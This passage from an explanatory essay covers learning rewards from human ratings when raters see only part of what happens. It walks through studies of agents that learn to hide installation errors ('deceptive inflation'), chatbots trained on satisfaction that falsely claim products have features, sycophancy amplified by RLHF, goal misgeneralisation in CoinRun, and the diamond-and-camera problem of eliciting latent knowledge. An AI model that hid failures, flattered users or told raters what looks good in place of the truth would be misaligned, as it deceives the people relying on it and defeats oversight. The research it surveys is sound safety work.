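| Tries CUDA and reports any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

An agent trained on her ratings will hide its errors, even though she thinks half of all quiet logs hide a failure. She would prevent this only by rating a quiet log below an open failure, which she will do only if she thinks more than five in six quiet logs hide a failure. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents, varying the rater's suspicion and the penalty for hiding errors, and the agents' behaviour changed exactly where this calculation predicts.

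### Why the two kinds of rater agree

Let G(s) be how much the rater values a history s, meaning everything that happened on the computer. Let B(s | o) be the probability she gives to that history after reading the log o. If she wants real outcomes, she values the log at the average worth of what may lie behind it:

V(o) = Σ B(s | o)·G(s),

where the sum runs over all possible histories.

A second rater might care only about the logs, not about what happens to the computer, and value each log o at exactly V(o). In the Boltzmann model, the chance that a rater prefers one log to another depends only on the difference in value between the two logs. Both raters assign the same value to any given log, so they are equally likely to give any particular rating, however many logs they compare.

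The second rater's reward function is experience-based, since it depends only on what she perceives. In the daughter's ordinary weeks, the two hypotheses predicted the same choices because her beliefs matched the facts. The rater's beliefs about the computer are often wrong, but her ratings depend only on what she believes, so they can't show which hypothesis is true either.

Standard RLHF doesn't leave the matter open. It treats the rater as if she had seen the whole history, and so gives each history the value of its log:

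G_obs(s) = V(O(s)),

where O(s) is the log that history s produces. Lang and colleagues prove that, if a given history always produces the same log, unlimited comparisons lead RLHF to this function, apart from a constant. It gives an honest stop and a hidden failure the same value, −2, although the first rater puts them 6 apart. RLHF learns the second rater's reward function even when it gets its ratings from the first.

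This is consistent with Bayes' rule, under which a careful rater's average confidence equals the true probability only if she knows how the agent behaves. If she knew that the agent always tried CUDA and hid its errors, she would know that a quiet log meant a failure and would value it at −5. The plan would then look worth 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 5 = 3, its true value. In practice, training changes the agent's behaviour, and the rater may not update her beliefs to match.

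### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A history's *overestimation error* is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and its *underestimation error* is the amount by which G_obs falls short of G. Each error is zero when it doesn't apply. Lang and colleagues average each error over all the histories a policy might produce, then compare the trained policy's averages with those of the truly best policy.

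A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better to raters than the truly best policy and has a larger average overestimation error. It shows *overjustification* if it is worse than the truly best policy and has a smaller average underestimation error. In that case, the agent gives up real value while correcting the rater's low opinion of its work. Neither definition requires intent.

Lang and colleagues prove that, if each history always produces the same log, deceptive inflation, overjustification or both must occur whenever RLHF and the rater's true values disagree about which policies are best. A policy that is best under G_obs but not under G must show at least one of these problems relative to a policy that is best under G but not under G_obs.

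A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, so this difference must be larger for the trained policy. Raters must therefore overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, on average. In the CUDA example, the difference is 1.5 for hiding errors, all of it from overestimation, and 0 for reporting them.

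The same example produces overjustification if CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing. The agent should then stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, because trying CUDA openly is worth −2.5. But if the rater thinks a quiet log means a hidden failure 90% of the time, stopping looks worth −4.4 to her, so the trained agent tries to install CUDA even though it will probably fail. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire hour-long meeting telling an adviser about last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

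Raising or lowering trust can't always solve the problem. In a second example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and can add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log records NumPy only if the installation fails. A success is worth 5 and a failure is worth -1, so a default installation with an even chance of success is worth 2 on average. The agent can also request a detailed log, which would prove a success, but reading it would reduce the value to the rater by 1.

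If the rater sees a quiet log and assigns probability t to NumPy being installed, doing nothing looks worth 5t to her, while trying the detailed installation looks worth 1.5. RLHF therefore favours skipping NumPy if t is above 0.3 and producing the long log if t is below 0.3. A default installation never looks best, because it produces the same quiet log as skipping when it succeeds and an error when it fails.

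### When the learner knows what the rater believes

Some of the trouble comes from treating the rater as if she saw everything. If the learner is instead given exactly what she believes after reading each log, it can search for values to assign to the hidden histories that would explain her ratings, but many different sets of values may explain them.

Suppose a rater thinks that a certain appearance is genuine with probability 0.9 and faked with probability 0.1, and values it at 5. Any values for the genuine and faked results fit if they satisfy

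0.9 × genuine + 0.1 × faked = 5.

The values (5, 5) fit, and describe someone who cares only about the appearance. The values (5.56, 0) also fit, after rounding, and describe someone who wants only the genuine result. The values (0, 50) fit equally well, but a machine that adopted them would produce fakes. As in the coin toss with a million-pound prize and fine, the values are averaged, but here they are weighted by the rater's beliefs instead of real chances. Unlike rewards on states that never arise, these values concern outcomes that the agent can easily bring about.

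The general theorem uses two operations. The first, B, gives each log a value by averaging the values of histories according to the rater's beliefs. Its *kernel*, ker B, contains every change to the values of histories that averages to zero for every log. Moving from (5, 5) to (0, 50) is such a change, because 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 45 = 0. The second, Γ, gives each history a total by adding up the rewards of its states. Its *image*, im Γ, contains every set of totals that some reward function could produce.

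Lang and colleagues prove that another function G̃ predicts exactly the same ratings as the true G if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ,

where c is a constant. In words, a change to the values is undetectable if the rater's beliefs average it away for every log and rewards on individual states could produce it. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the ratings settle everything that affects behaviour.

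The second condition can remove the ambiguity. In the NumPy example, the quiet log could mean a successful installation or none. But the situations with no installation also occur in histories with other logs, so the learner can work out that no installation is worth 0. If the rater values the quiet log at 0.5 and thinks there is a 10% chance that NumPy is installed, a successful installation with a quiet log must be worth 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

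In the CUDA example, more than one reward function fits the ratings. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors, so the ratings determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. A reward function that assigns a very high value to success with errors discarded could fit the ratings perfectly, and an agent trained on it would discard errors every time.

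Lang and colleagues tested both methods with a simulated rater, whose exact choice probabilities they gave to the learner. Each row of this table is a separate test:

| Task and rater's belief | RLHF that ignores beliefs | RLHF that models beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success; she suspects a hidden failure half the time | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success; she suspects a hidden failure 90% of the time | Tries openly | Stops (best) |
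| NumPy, 50% chance of success; she is 90% confident that silence means success | Skips NumPy | Default installation (best) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success; she is 10% confident that silence means success | Detailed log | Default installation (best) |

Modelling beliefs helped in three of the four tests. Lang and colleagues attribute the failure in the first test to the remaining ambiguity, and the success in the second, which had the same ambiguity, to luck. So the reliable improvements are the two NumPy results, which the theorem predicts. Some functions that fit the ratings can lead to worse behaviour than RLHF that ignores beliefs.

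A developer could reduce the ambiguity by paying some raters to inspect the computer. If a rater knew a result was faked and valued it at 0, that rating would rule out both (5, 5) and (0, 50). Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few of these expensive ratings with many cheap ones. They also suggest letting raters question the agent about what it did. The difficulty of doing this is the subject of a well-known thought experiment about a diamond that people can see only through a camera.

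### Finding out what raters believe

In the simulated tests, the researchers chose the rater's beliefs and gave them to the learner. With a real person, the learner would have to estimate both her beliefs and her values, and Rawat and Rust point out that choices alone generally can't identify both. For example, a rater who values the quiet CUDA log at −2 may suspect a hidden failure half the time and value a failure at −5, or suspect one a quarter of the time and value a failure at −11, since 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 and 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 11 both equal −2.

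The estimate of the rater's beliefs may not need to be perfect. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. If the learner in the NumPy example used 11% instead of 10% for the rater's confidence, it would infer a value of about 4.5 instead of 5 for a quiet success.

People reading a computer's log don't assign a probability to every possible history of the computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose describing beliefs by *features* instead, such as whether a robot is holding a ball. If the learning algorithm accounted for raters mistaking a hovering gripper for one holding the ball, it could attribute their good ratings to holding the ball.

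In their model, the value of a history is the sum of its features' values, weighted by how strongly each feature is present. The rater uses the same values but weights them by how strongly she *believes* each feature is present. Since a feature has the same value wherever it occurs, ratings of different observations can be combined. Suppose the rater, who thought the first appearance was 90% likely to be genuine, thinks a second is only 60% likely to be. She will value the second at 5 if her values are (5, 5) and at 20 if they are (0, 50), so her rating of it shows which pair is right.

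Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when it leaves no ambiguity of this kind. A model is complete, for example, if the rater's beliefs vary enough across observations to cover every combination of features that can occur. If she always thought that appearances were 90% likely to be genuine, more ratings wouldn't remove the ambiguity.

They also prove that a complete model can replace the rater's true beliefs without matching them exactly, as long as it *covers* them, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and ratings that her true beliefs allow. They suggest building such models from large AI models, whose internal representations researchers can partly translate into concepts that people understand. The paper doesn't test this proposal on real raters. A model built this way would also need to capture mistakes that the rater makes and the AI model doesn't.

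More ratings can't make up for a poor model of what is hidden. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study the reverse problem, in which the learner can't see the full situation, such as a user's goals or mood, and has to infer it with an imperfect model. They prove an upper limit on the error in the learned reward, provided that the effects of past mistakes fade quickly enough. One part of this limit shrinks as people make more comparisons, but another part, which comes from the imperfect model, stays the same.

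Asking raters to explain themselves may not help much either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly reversed some of people's choices between unfamiliar texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the reversals. Their preferences may have been weak, but if someone will accept the opposite choice as her own, it would be hard to learn what she believed when she chose. AI judges weren't a dependable substitute, since the share of reversals they missed rose from almost none to over 50% when Wu hid their earlier reasoning from them.

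Wu also used a reward model trained on partly corrupted comparisons to pick the best of several answers. With half of the comparisons corrupted, its picks were no better than random, as expected, because reversing half of all comparisons at random leaves no information in them. But the reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only the scores would have seen steady improvement.

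### Approval and correctness in language models

A chatbot has more control over what a rater sees than an agent that installs software, because the rater may see only the chatbot's words. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training language models on ratings that can be wrong makes them more convincing without making them more accurate.

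Researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more for correct judgements. The researchers could check these judgements because people working without time limits had already found the right answers and written thorough tests for the programs.

In three versions of the experiment, RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed correctness. With a reward model trained on the question-answering task, the share of wrong answers that raters approved rose from 41% to 65%. For wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the raters wrote, and the programs were harder to read.

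Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original experiments still suggest that a badly designed reward can make a model's errors harder to spot, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF does so.

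Later work used a simpler setting, in which a chatbot advises shoppers. For Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, the chatbot could see eight features of each product, such as a television's resolution, but the shopper could not. One version of the chatbot learned from ratings given straight after the conversation. The other learned from *hindsight* ratings, given after the rater had seen what would probably follow from the purchase. A larger AI model supplied the ratings for training, and 200 people then tried the chatbots:

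| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning whether the product was suitable (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People who used the first chatbot would on average have done better to buy nothing, which counted as 0. Yet they were as satisfied at the time as the people who got better advice.

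*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines what chatbots trained on immediate satisfaction told shoppers. Before this training, one model claimed that a product had the feature the shopper wanted in 12% of cases where it had information to the contrary, and in 21% of cases where it had no information. Afterwards, the figures were 68% and 85%. The paper also measures the model's internal estimates, using the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concludes that the model had become less likely to report the truth but no more confused about it.

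This is close to what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. The shopper couldn't see the feature, so a false claim looked as good as a true one. The figures probably overstate the problem for commercial chatbots, since the training rewarded only satisfaction in one kind of conversation. But the experiment shows the mechanism more clearly than Wen and colleagues' programs do, because the researchers controlled exactly what information the chatbot had.

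Hindsight ratings help even when the outcomes are only simulated. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings can score well by raising the shopper's hopes. With hindsight ratings, a separate simulation determines what happens after the purchase, regardless of what the chatbot claimed, so the rater finds out if the television lacks the right resolution. But some outcomes are much harder to simulate, such as the effects of medical or financial advice over many years.

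The drop in satisfaction from 3.74 to 2.65 doesn't show whether shoppers wanted suitable products or just pleasant beliefs about them. Learning that a product is unsuitable is itself unpleasant, so the experience-based hypothesis predicts the drop too. Because hindsight restores the link between belief and fact that the daughter has in an ordinary week, it makes the chatbot more useful under either hypothesis but can't show which is true.

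Training can also turn a slight bias in ratings into a large one in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse *sycophancy*, which is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with the user's false belief gets the same reward, and so does every answer that corrects it. If a share a of the original model's answers agree, the share after training is

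a·exp(kd) / (a·exp(kd) + 1 − a),

where d is the extra reward for agreeing and k is how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model.

Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time. The reward model will then score agreement 0.2 higher. If the original model agreed with false beliefs 30% of the time, after training it will do so 34% of the time when k is 1 and 76% of the time when k is 10. If it almost never agreed to begin with, training will hardly change it. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this changed behaviour in every configuration they tried.

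One proposal is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. Whether raters would want this depends on why they preferred the agreeing answers. If they wanted correct answers and mistook the agreeing ones for correct, the penalty brings training closer to what they want. But if they simply enjoyed being told that they were right, it takes away something they wanted.

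To test whether people want pleasant conversations or want to be right, researchers could ask them to choose in advance between an assistant that agrees with them and one that corrects them. Researchers would warn them that they will sometimes tell the assistant something false but harmless, and that they will never discover the mistake unless it corrects them. Someone who wants only pleasant conversations should choose the assistant that agrees, while someone who wants to be right should choose the one that corrects her, even though she expects to enjoy it less. Showing raters the correct answer and asking them to choose again wouldn't separate these motives, because few people enjoy agreement they know is mistaken.

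## What trained networks pursue when two goals fit the training data

Even if two goals fit the training data equally well, a trained network will act one way or another when they conflict. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 100,000 computer-generated levels. It earned a reward only for touching the coin, which was always at the far right, next to a wall.

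Getting the coin and running to the right therefore earned the same reward in training, much as the daughter's belief about her father's health matches his actual health in an ordinary week. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the monsters, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. They compare it to Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability.

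An agent that only runs to the right will still hit some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of them, while a crude program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. This small difference may come only from the agent's skill at staying alive, since an agent that gets further passes more coins. In one level, the agent jumped against the end wall forever while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

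Small changes to the training levels can prevent this. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the levels, the agents went for it far more reliably. The coin doesn't have to move far either. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

For the daughter, 2% would be about one week a year. But 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000, and she won't get 2,000 offers of false reassurance.

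If the revealing levels are much rarer, ordinary training may miss them. Suppose the coin is away from the wall in one level in 10,000. An agent that always runs right then loses at most 0.01% of its average reward, so training puts almost no pressure on it to change. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) recommends training to reduce the agent's largest regret instead of its average regret, where *regret* is the gap between the agent's score in a level and the best possible score. An agent that always runs right has a large regret in levels where the coin is elsewhere, so the method focuses on those levels, however rare they are. It can do this only because the designers have already decided that the score should depend on getting the coin.

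### Preferences that nobody trained

"Run to the right" is only a guess about what the CoinRun agent learned. Its network had two parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that predicted how much reward was still to come. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from the game. Its predictions were much higher near the end wall than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference. They then made the wall passable. If the agent had been heading for where the critic predicted the most reward, it would have stopped at the wall, but it ran straight through all 114 times it got there. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so a designer who inspected only the critic would have misjudged what the agent would do.

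In another game, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so its choices depended more on colour than on shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied choices like this on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them on a second object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each, including some colours and shapes that were new to the agents. The agents had never seen two objects in one maze during training, so they had not been taught how to choose between them.

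The agents' choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent chose as in the Boltzmann model. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs, and for 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what happened with the line and the gem, so networks evidently don't all favour the same kind of feature. Their preferences also depended on the order of training. Agents still valued features of the first object after training on the second. If both objects were red, the agent came to value red more, and it learned to value the second object's shape much less than it otherwise would have.

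If reward learning works the same way, the order in which a learner gets information about the daughter could matter. A network trained first on photographs of her face might later learn little from her father's medical notes, because her smile would already predict her choices.

Brown and Young also built a simple model of how these preferences develop. It predicted the agents' choices well, even for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. A designer might use such a model to predict which of two goals a network will adopt, but so far it has been tried only on small agents in mazes.

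### Learned rewards that pass their tests

The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. In reward learning, a network learns the reward itself and can make the same kind of mistake. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on someone's arm. For each task, a known reward function was used to produce 52,326 comparisons between stretches of robot behaviour. A network learned a reward from these comparisons, and a robot then trained to maximise it.

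| Task | New comparisons the learned reward predicted correctly | Success of robots trained on the learned reward | Success of robots trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all of the feeding robot's training examples, the spoon was in front of the person's face. If x is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, a sensible reward would include −|x|, which is highest when the spoon is at the mouth. The network learned something closer to −x. The two are equal whenever the spoon is in front of the mouth, but when the spoon is 10 cm behind it (x = −10), −|x| is −10 and −x is +10. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

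The robot's behaviour scored an average of 277 under the learned reward, while a robot that fed people properly scored only 124, so the robot had not simply failed to find a better plan.

This could not show up in the test comparisons, because they came from the same kinds of behaviour as the training comparisons. A robot that maximises the learned reward soon reaches situations that none of the comparisons covered. In some of the experiments, a reward model that was 99.5% accurate on new comparisons led to worse behaviour than one that was 98.5% accurate. When Tien and colleagues penalised the robot for straying from the training examples, it performed even worse.

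They also compared reward models with and without information about the food. In one comparison, the feeding robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model had this information and 4% of the time when it did not. Without it, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot that lacked the same information but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information impaired reward learning but hardly affected the robot's ability to do the task. Similarly, a learner that sees only the daughter's face can reward her father's health only through her smile.

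Too much information also led to the wrong behavior. The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin, because fast joint movement happened to go with high rewards in the training examples. It did much better when the researchers removed joint speeds and other irrelevant measurements. They could do this because they had written the true reward and knew that joint speed wasn't part of it. A designer can't remove measurements from the daughter's data this way, because the designer doesn't know whether her smile is irrelevant.

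### Mistaking the means for the end

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in a maze of keys and chests, rewarding it only for opening chests. Each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

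Marklund and colleagues point out that a learned reward can contain the same mistake, and that even a small amount of it can do great harm. The daughter's time can illustrate their three-state example. Suppose an hour at home is worth 0 to her, an hour's drive is worth −1 and an hour with her father is worth 20. After each visit she spends an average of 98 hours at home before she can set off again. A full round therefore takes an average of 100 hours and has a total value of 19, or 0.19 an hour, and no plan has a higher average.

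Suppose a learner infers from how willingly she sets off that the drive is worth a twentieth as much as the visit, and so gives driving a reward of +1. Under this reward, a normal round earns 21 in 100 hours, or 0.21 an hour, while driving without ever arriving earns 1 an hour. A machine that used this reward to plan her time would keep her driving forever. Her true reward would then be −1 an hour, the worst possible result.

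Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion with a number β between 0 and 1. Apart from scale and a constant, the learned reward is

(1 − β)·r + β·V,

where r is the true reward and V is the value, which includes what the person expects to follow. Compared with being at home, being on the road has a value of about 18.6 to the daughter, because a visit comes next. The learned reward for driving is therefore −(1 − β) + 18.6β, and the machine keeps her driving once β is above about 0.06. In the three-state example, they prove that any fixed amount of confusion has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and the wait between visits is long enough.

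In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from comparisons climbed to the top rung and stayed there instead of going on to the key. Marklund and colleagues imagine a more serious case in which an AI therapist treats people who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists ask these patients to wait a minute before washing, then longer and longer. An AI that learned to value the first short delay for its own sake might keep asking for short delays and never cure anyone.

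With the daughter, the confusion could go in either direction. Suppose she wants her father to be well and values good news only as a sign that he is. If reports are right 95% of the time, good news after a visit raises her confidence that he is well from 90% to 99.4%. A week with good news therefore looks better to her by 0.094, even though she doesn't value the news itself. A learner that treats this increase as a reward for the news will have a reason to send her good news, whether or not it is true.

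If she wants only peace of mind, her father's health matters to her only because it makes good news likely later. The learner could then wrongly reward his health for its own sake and waste her money on treatment she would never hear about. The opposite mistake, rewarding her peace of mind when she wants him to be healthy, could leave him ill with nobody looking for a doctor.

*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a way to reduce the confusion. Suppose people compare clips of a robot looking for treasure in the corner of a grid, and they prefer a clip in which it gets closer, even if it hasn't reached the treasure. The usual method can only account for this preference by rewarding the squares along the way. The paper's alternative learns rewards and values separately, and scores each clip by the rewards within it plus the value of the square where the robot ends up.

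This could help a learner see that the daughter doesn't enjoy driving, since the drive and the visit happen at different times and a drive sometimes ends in a breakdown. It can't separate her father's health from the good news she receives if the two always occur together. Van Roy adds that people may judge a situation by their own distinctions, which the learner then has to discover along with the rewards.

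### The diamond and the camera

Even a learner that knew the daughter wanted her father to be well would have to find out whether he was. Christiano, Cotra and Xu studied this kind of problem through a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible action, and chooses actions whose predicted videos look good to people. Some of its plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect.

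To predict the video correctly, the part of the system that makes the prediction must take the trick into account in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose training a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply the right answers in simple cases, where they understand what happened. The researchers hope the reporter will also answer correctly in cases that people don't understand.

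Two different reporters would fit the training answers. A *direct translator* extracts the diamond's location from the predictor's calculations and puts it into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. In the training cases the person's belief is correct, so the two reporters always give the same answers. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits the training data better because it copies the mistakes.

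In the daughter's case, a direct translator would report her father's health and a human simulator would report what she would believe about it. A machine that optimized the human simulator's answers would be following an experience-based reward, even if its designers had intended an outcome-based one.

More informative training data might help. Someone who planned and carried out a trick on the vault would know more than a viewer and could supply the answers. But the reporter could learn to simulate a very thorough viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. It would still miss tricks that depend on facts nobody knows.

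Christiano and colleagues also looked for penalties that would make training favour the direct translator. They found a possible counterexample to each:

| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favour the direct translator | How a human simulator might still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A human simulator needs a whole model of how people think | The predictor's picture of the world may be so complicated that translating it is harder still |
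| Long calculations | The translator can reuse what the predictor has worked out | Working out what a person would believe may be quick |
| Using results that the predictor reaches late | The simulator needs the finished video, but the translator needs only the diamond's position | If a robber fixes the camera first, the viewer's belief is predictable before the theft is |
| Working with many different predictors | The simulator needs only a video, which any predictor can supply | It could check which predictor it has and talk nonsense with all the others |
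| Inconsistent answers | The simulator might report a theft in one case and miss it in an almost identical one | It could work out which answers would look consistent to people |

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had posed the problem, held a contest for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One winning idea concerned a robber who raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond. A viewer would see the screen go up if it rose slowly, but not if it rose between two frames. A small change in speed would therefore make a human simulator switch from "stolen" to "safe", though almost nothing in the vault had changed. The proposal was to penalise such sudden changes in the answers. But the predictor might store its knowledge in something like sentences, where adding the word "not" is a small change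 with a large effect. The honest answers would then change suddenly too.

These counterexamples only have to be possible, not likely, because Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work in the worst case. A penalty that fails this standard might still work on the networks people actually train. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

Later tests on real models give some reason for worry. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) examined ways of getting true answers from models on questions where people can't supply reliable ones, some using carefully worded prompts and others reading the model's internal activity. All of these methods did worse when the data had a very noticeable feature other than truth. Combining methods helped with some of these features but didn't solve the problem.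 What a viewer would believe could easily be such a feature.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that describes a language model's internal activity in ordinary sentences, without human-labeled examples. A description might mention that someone had tampered with the camera. But people would need a way to check the description that didn't depend on whether it sounded right to them. Otherwise they would again be rewarding whatever a viewer finds convincing.

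Christiano returned to lead the Alignment Research Center in 2026 and wrote in *Returning to ARC* that there are still "only very crude tools" for controlling how models generalise. The center now wants to explain in detail how a network produces its behaviour in training, then use that explanation to predict what the network will do elsewhere. Christiano gives this work about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete.

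### From networks to people

The designers of CoinRun knew that they wanted the coin, and the owner of the vault knows that she wants the diamond, so they can recognise a mistake. Nobody can check a learner's conclusion about the daughter this way, because what she wants isn't known in advance. If researchers solved the diamond problem, a machine could find out whether her father was well even when she was mistaken about it, but it still wouldn't know how much it mattered to her whether he really was well.

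The goal that a network happens to learn isn't evidence about her either. One network might base its reward on her smile, and another with a different design or training history might base it on her father's medical notes, after seeing exactly the same Sundays. (Whether the simpler hypothesis is more likely to be true is a separate question from which one a network finds easier to learn.)

The results on learned rewards apply to her more directly. A reward function that predicts 98% of her ordinary choices could still be badly wrong about fake video calls, just as the feeding robot's reward was wrong about the back of the head.

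A designer can at least avoid leaving the choice to the network. Armstrong and colleagues built an agent that explored 50 CoinRun levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving rewards. It formed two hypotheses about what had earned the reward in training and showed a person a typical high-scoring picture for each. After one answer and further training, it got the coin in 71.7% of levels. A version that never asked and aimed for the average of the two rewards got it in 65.4%. The method is proprietary and the paper doesn't explain its main algorithm, but the idea of keeping both hypotheses doesn't depend on those details.

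A machine working for the daughter could do the same when choosing between the doctor and the fake calls. If it considers both hypotheses equally likely, the calls are worth 0.5 on average and the doctor 0.7, so it should find the doctor without asking her. But if the doctor's chance of success were only 0.4, the calls would have the higher average value, and the machine would have good reason to ask her first. It would have to ask long before her father fell ill, because she would be unlikely to believe the fake calls if she had just approved them.

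## Whether simplicity, evolution or people's own word can settle the matter

A machine that keeps both hypotheses about the daughter still has to assign each a probability. Her choices on ordinary Sundays don't change its starting probabilities, so it needs some other reason to favour one hypothesis. It might favour the simpler one, the one describing a desire that evolution was more likely to produce, or the one she endorses when asked.

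### Which hypothesis is simpler

*Occam's razor* is the rule of preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit the evidence equally well. To make the rule exact, theorists write each hypothesis as a computer program and count the bits in the shortest version. A *simplicity prior* halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so a hypothesis ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less likely.

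Experience-based reward can look simpler because it uses a single measure of value. Suppose the daughter wants a thousand things, from a healthy father to a win for her football team, and wants them all because they feel good. Her reward function then needs only one instruction, to add up the pleasure, while an outcome-based one needs a thousand weighted entries. De Font-Reaulx (2025) notes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that if people valued things exactly in proportion to pleasure and pain, it would be relatively easy to predict how they would value something new.

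But to predict what she does on Sundays, a learner must also represent how much her father's health pleases her. The thousand entries have only moved from her reward function to the description of her mind. De Font-Reaulx adds that pleasure and pain have turned out to be an implausible account of the basic reward in human psychology.

Whether outcome-based reward is simpler may depend on what the machine can easily describe. It can look simpler because it needs no model of a mind. "She believes that her father is well" adds a belief to the statement "Her father is well." But for a machine with a camera on the daughter's face, her relief may be easy to describe, while describing her father's health requires a lot of medical knowledge. Christiano and colleagues found a similar difficulty when they considered penalising complexity in the reporter for the diamond vault.

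Which hypothesis is simpler therefore depends on what the chosen language can describe briefly. Suppose that in a language designed for doctors, describing the father's health takes 20 bits and describing her belief about it takes 35. The simplicity prior then favours the outcome-based hypothesis by 2¹⁵ to 1, or 32,768 to 1. In a language designed for reading faces, the lengths, and therefore the odds, could be reversed.

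Armstrong and Mindermann point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that switching languages changes the length of any description by at most a constant, the length of a translation program, but that this constant can be arbitrarily large. Since observing the daughter's ordinary weeks never changes the starting odds, the choice of language would permanently determine the answer. Which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

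### When the person may be irrational

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result concerns the learner's model of how the daughter chooses. They call this a *planner*: a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy, including any biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the policy. They prove that any reward function at all fits it, given a suitable planner. Each line of this table fits a daughter who visits every Sunday:

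| How she chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|
| She picks the best option | Her father to be well |
| She picks the worst option | Her father to be ill |
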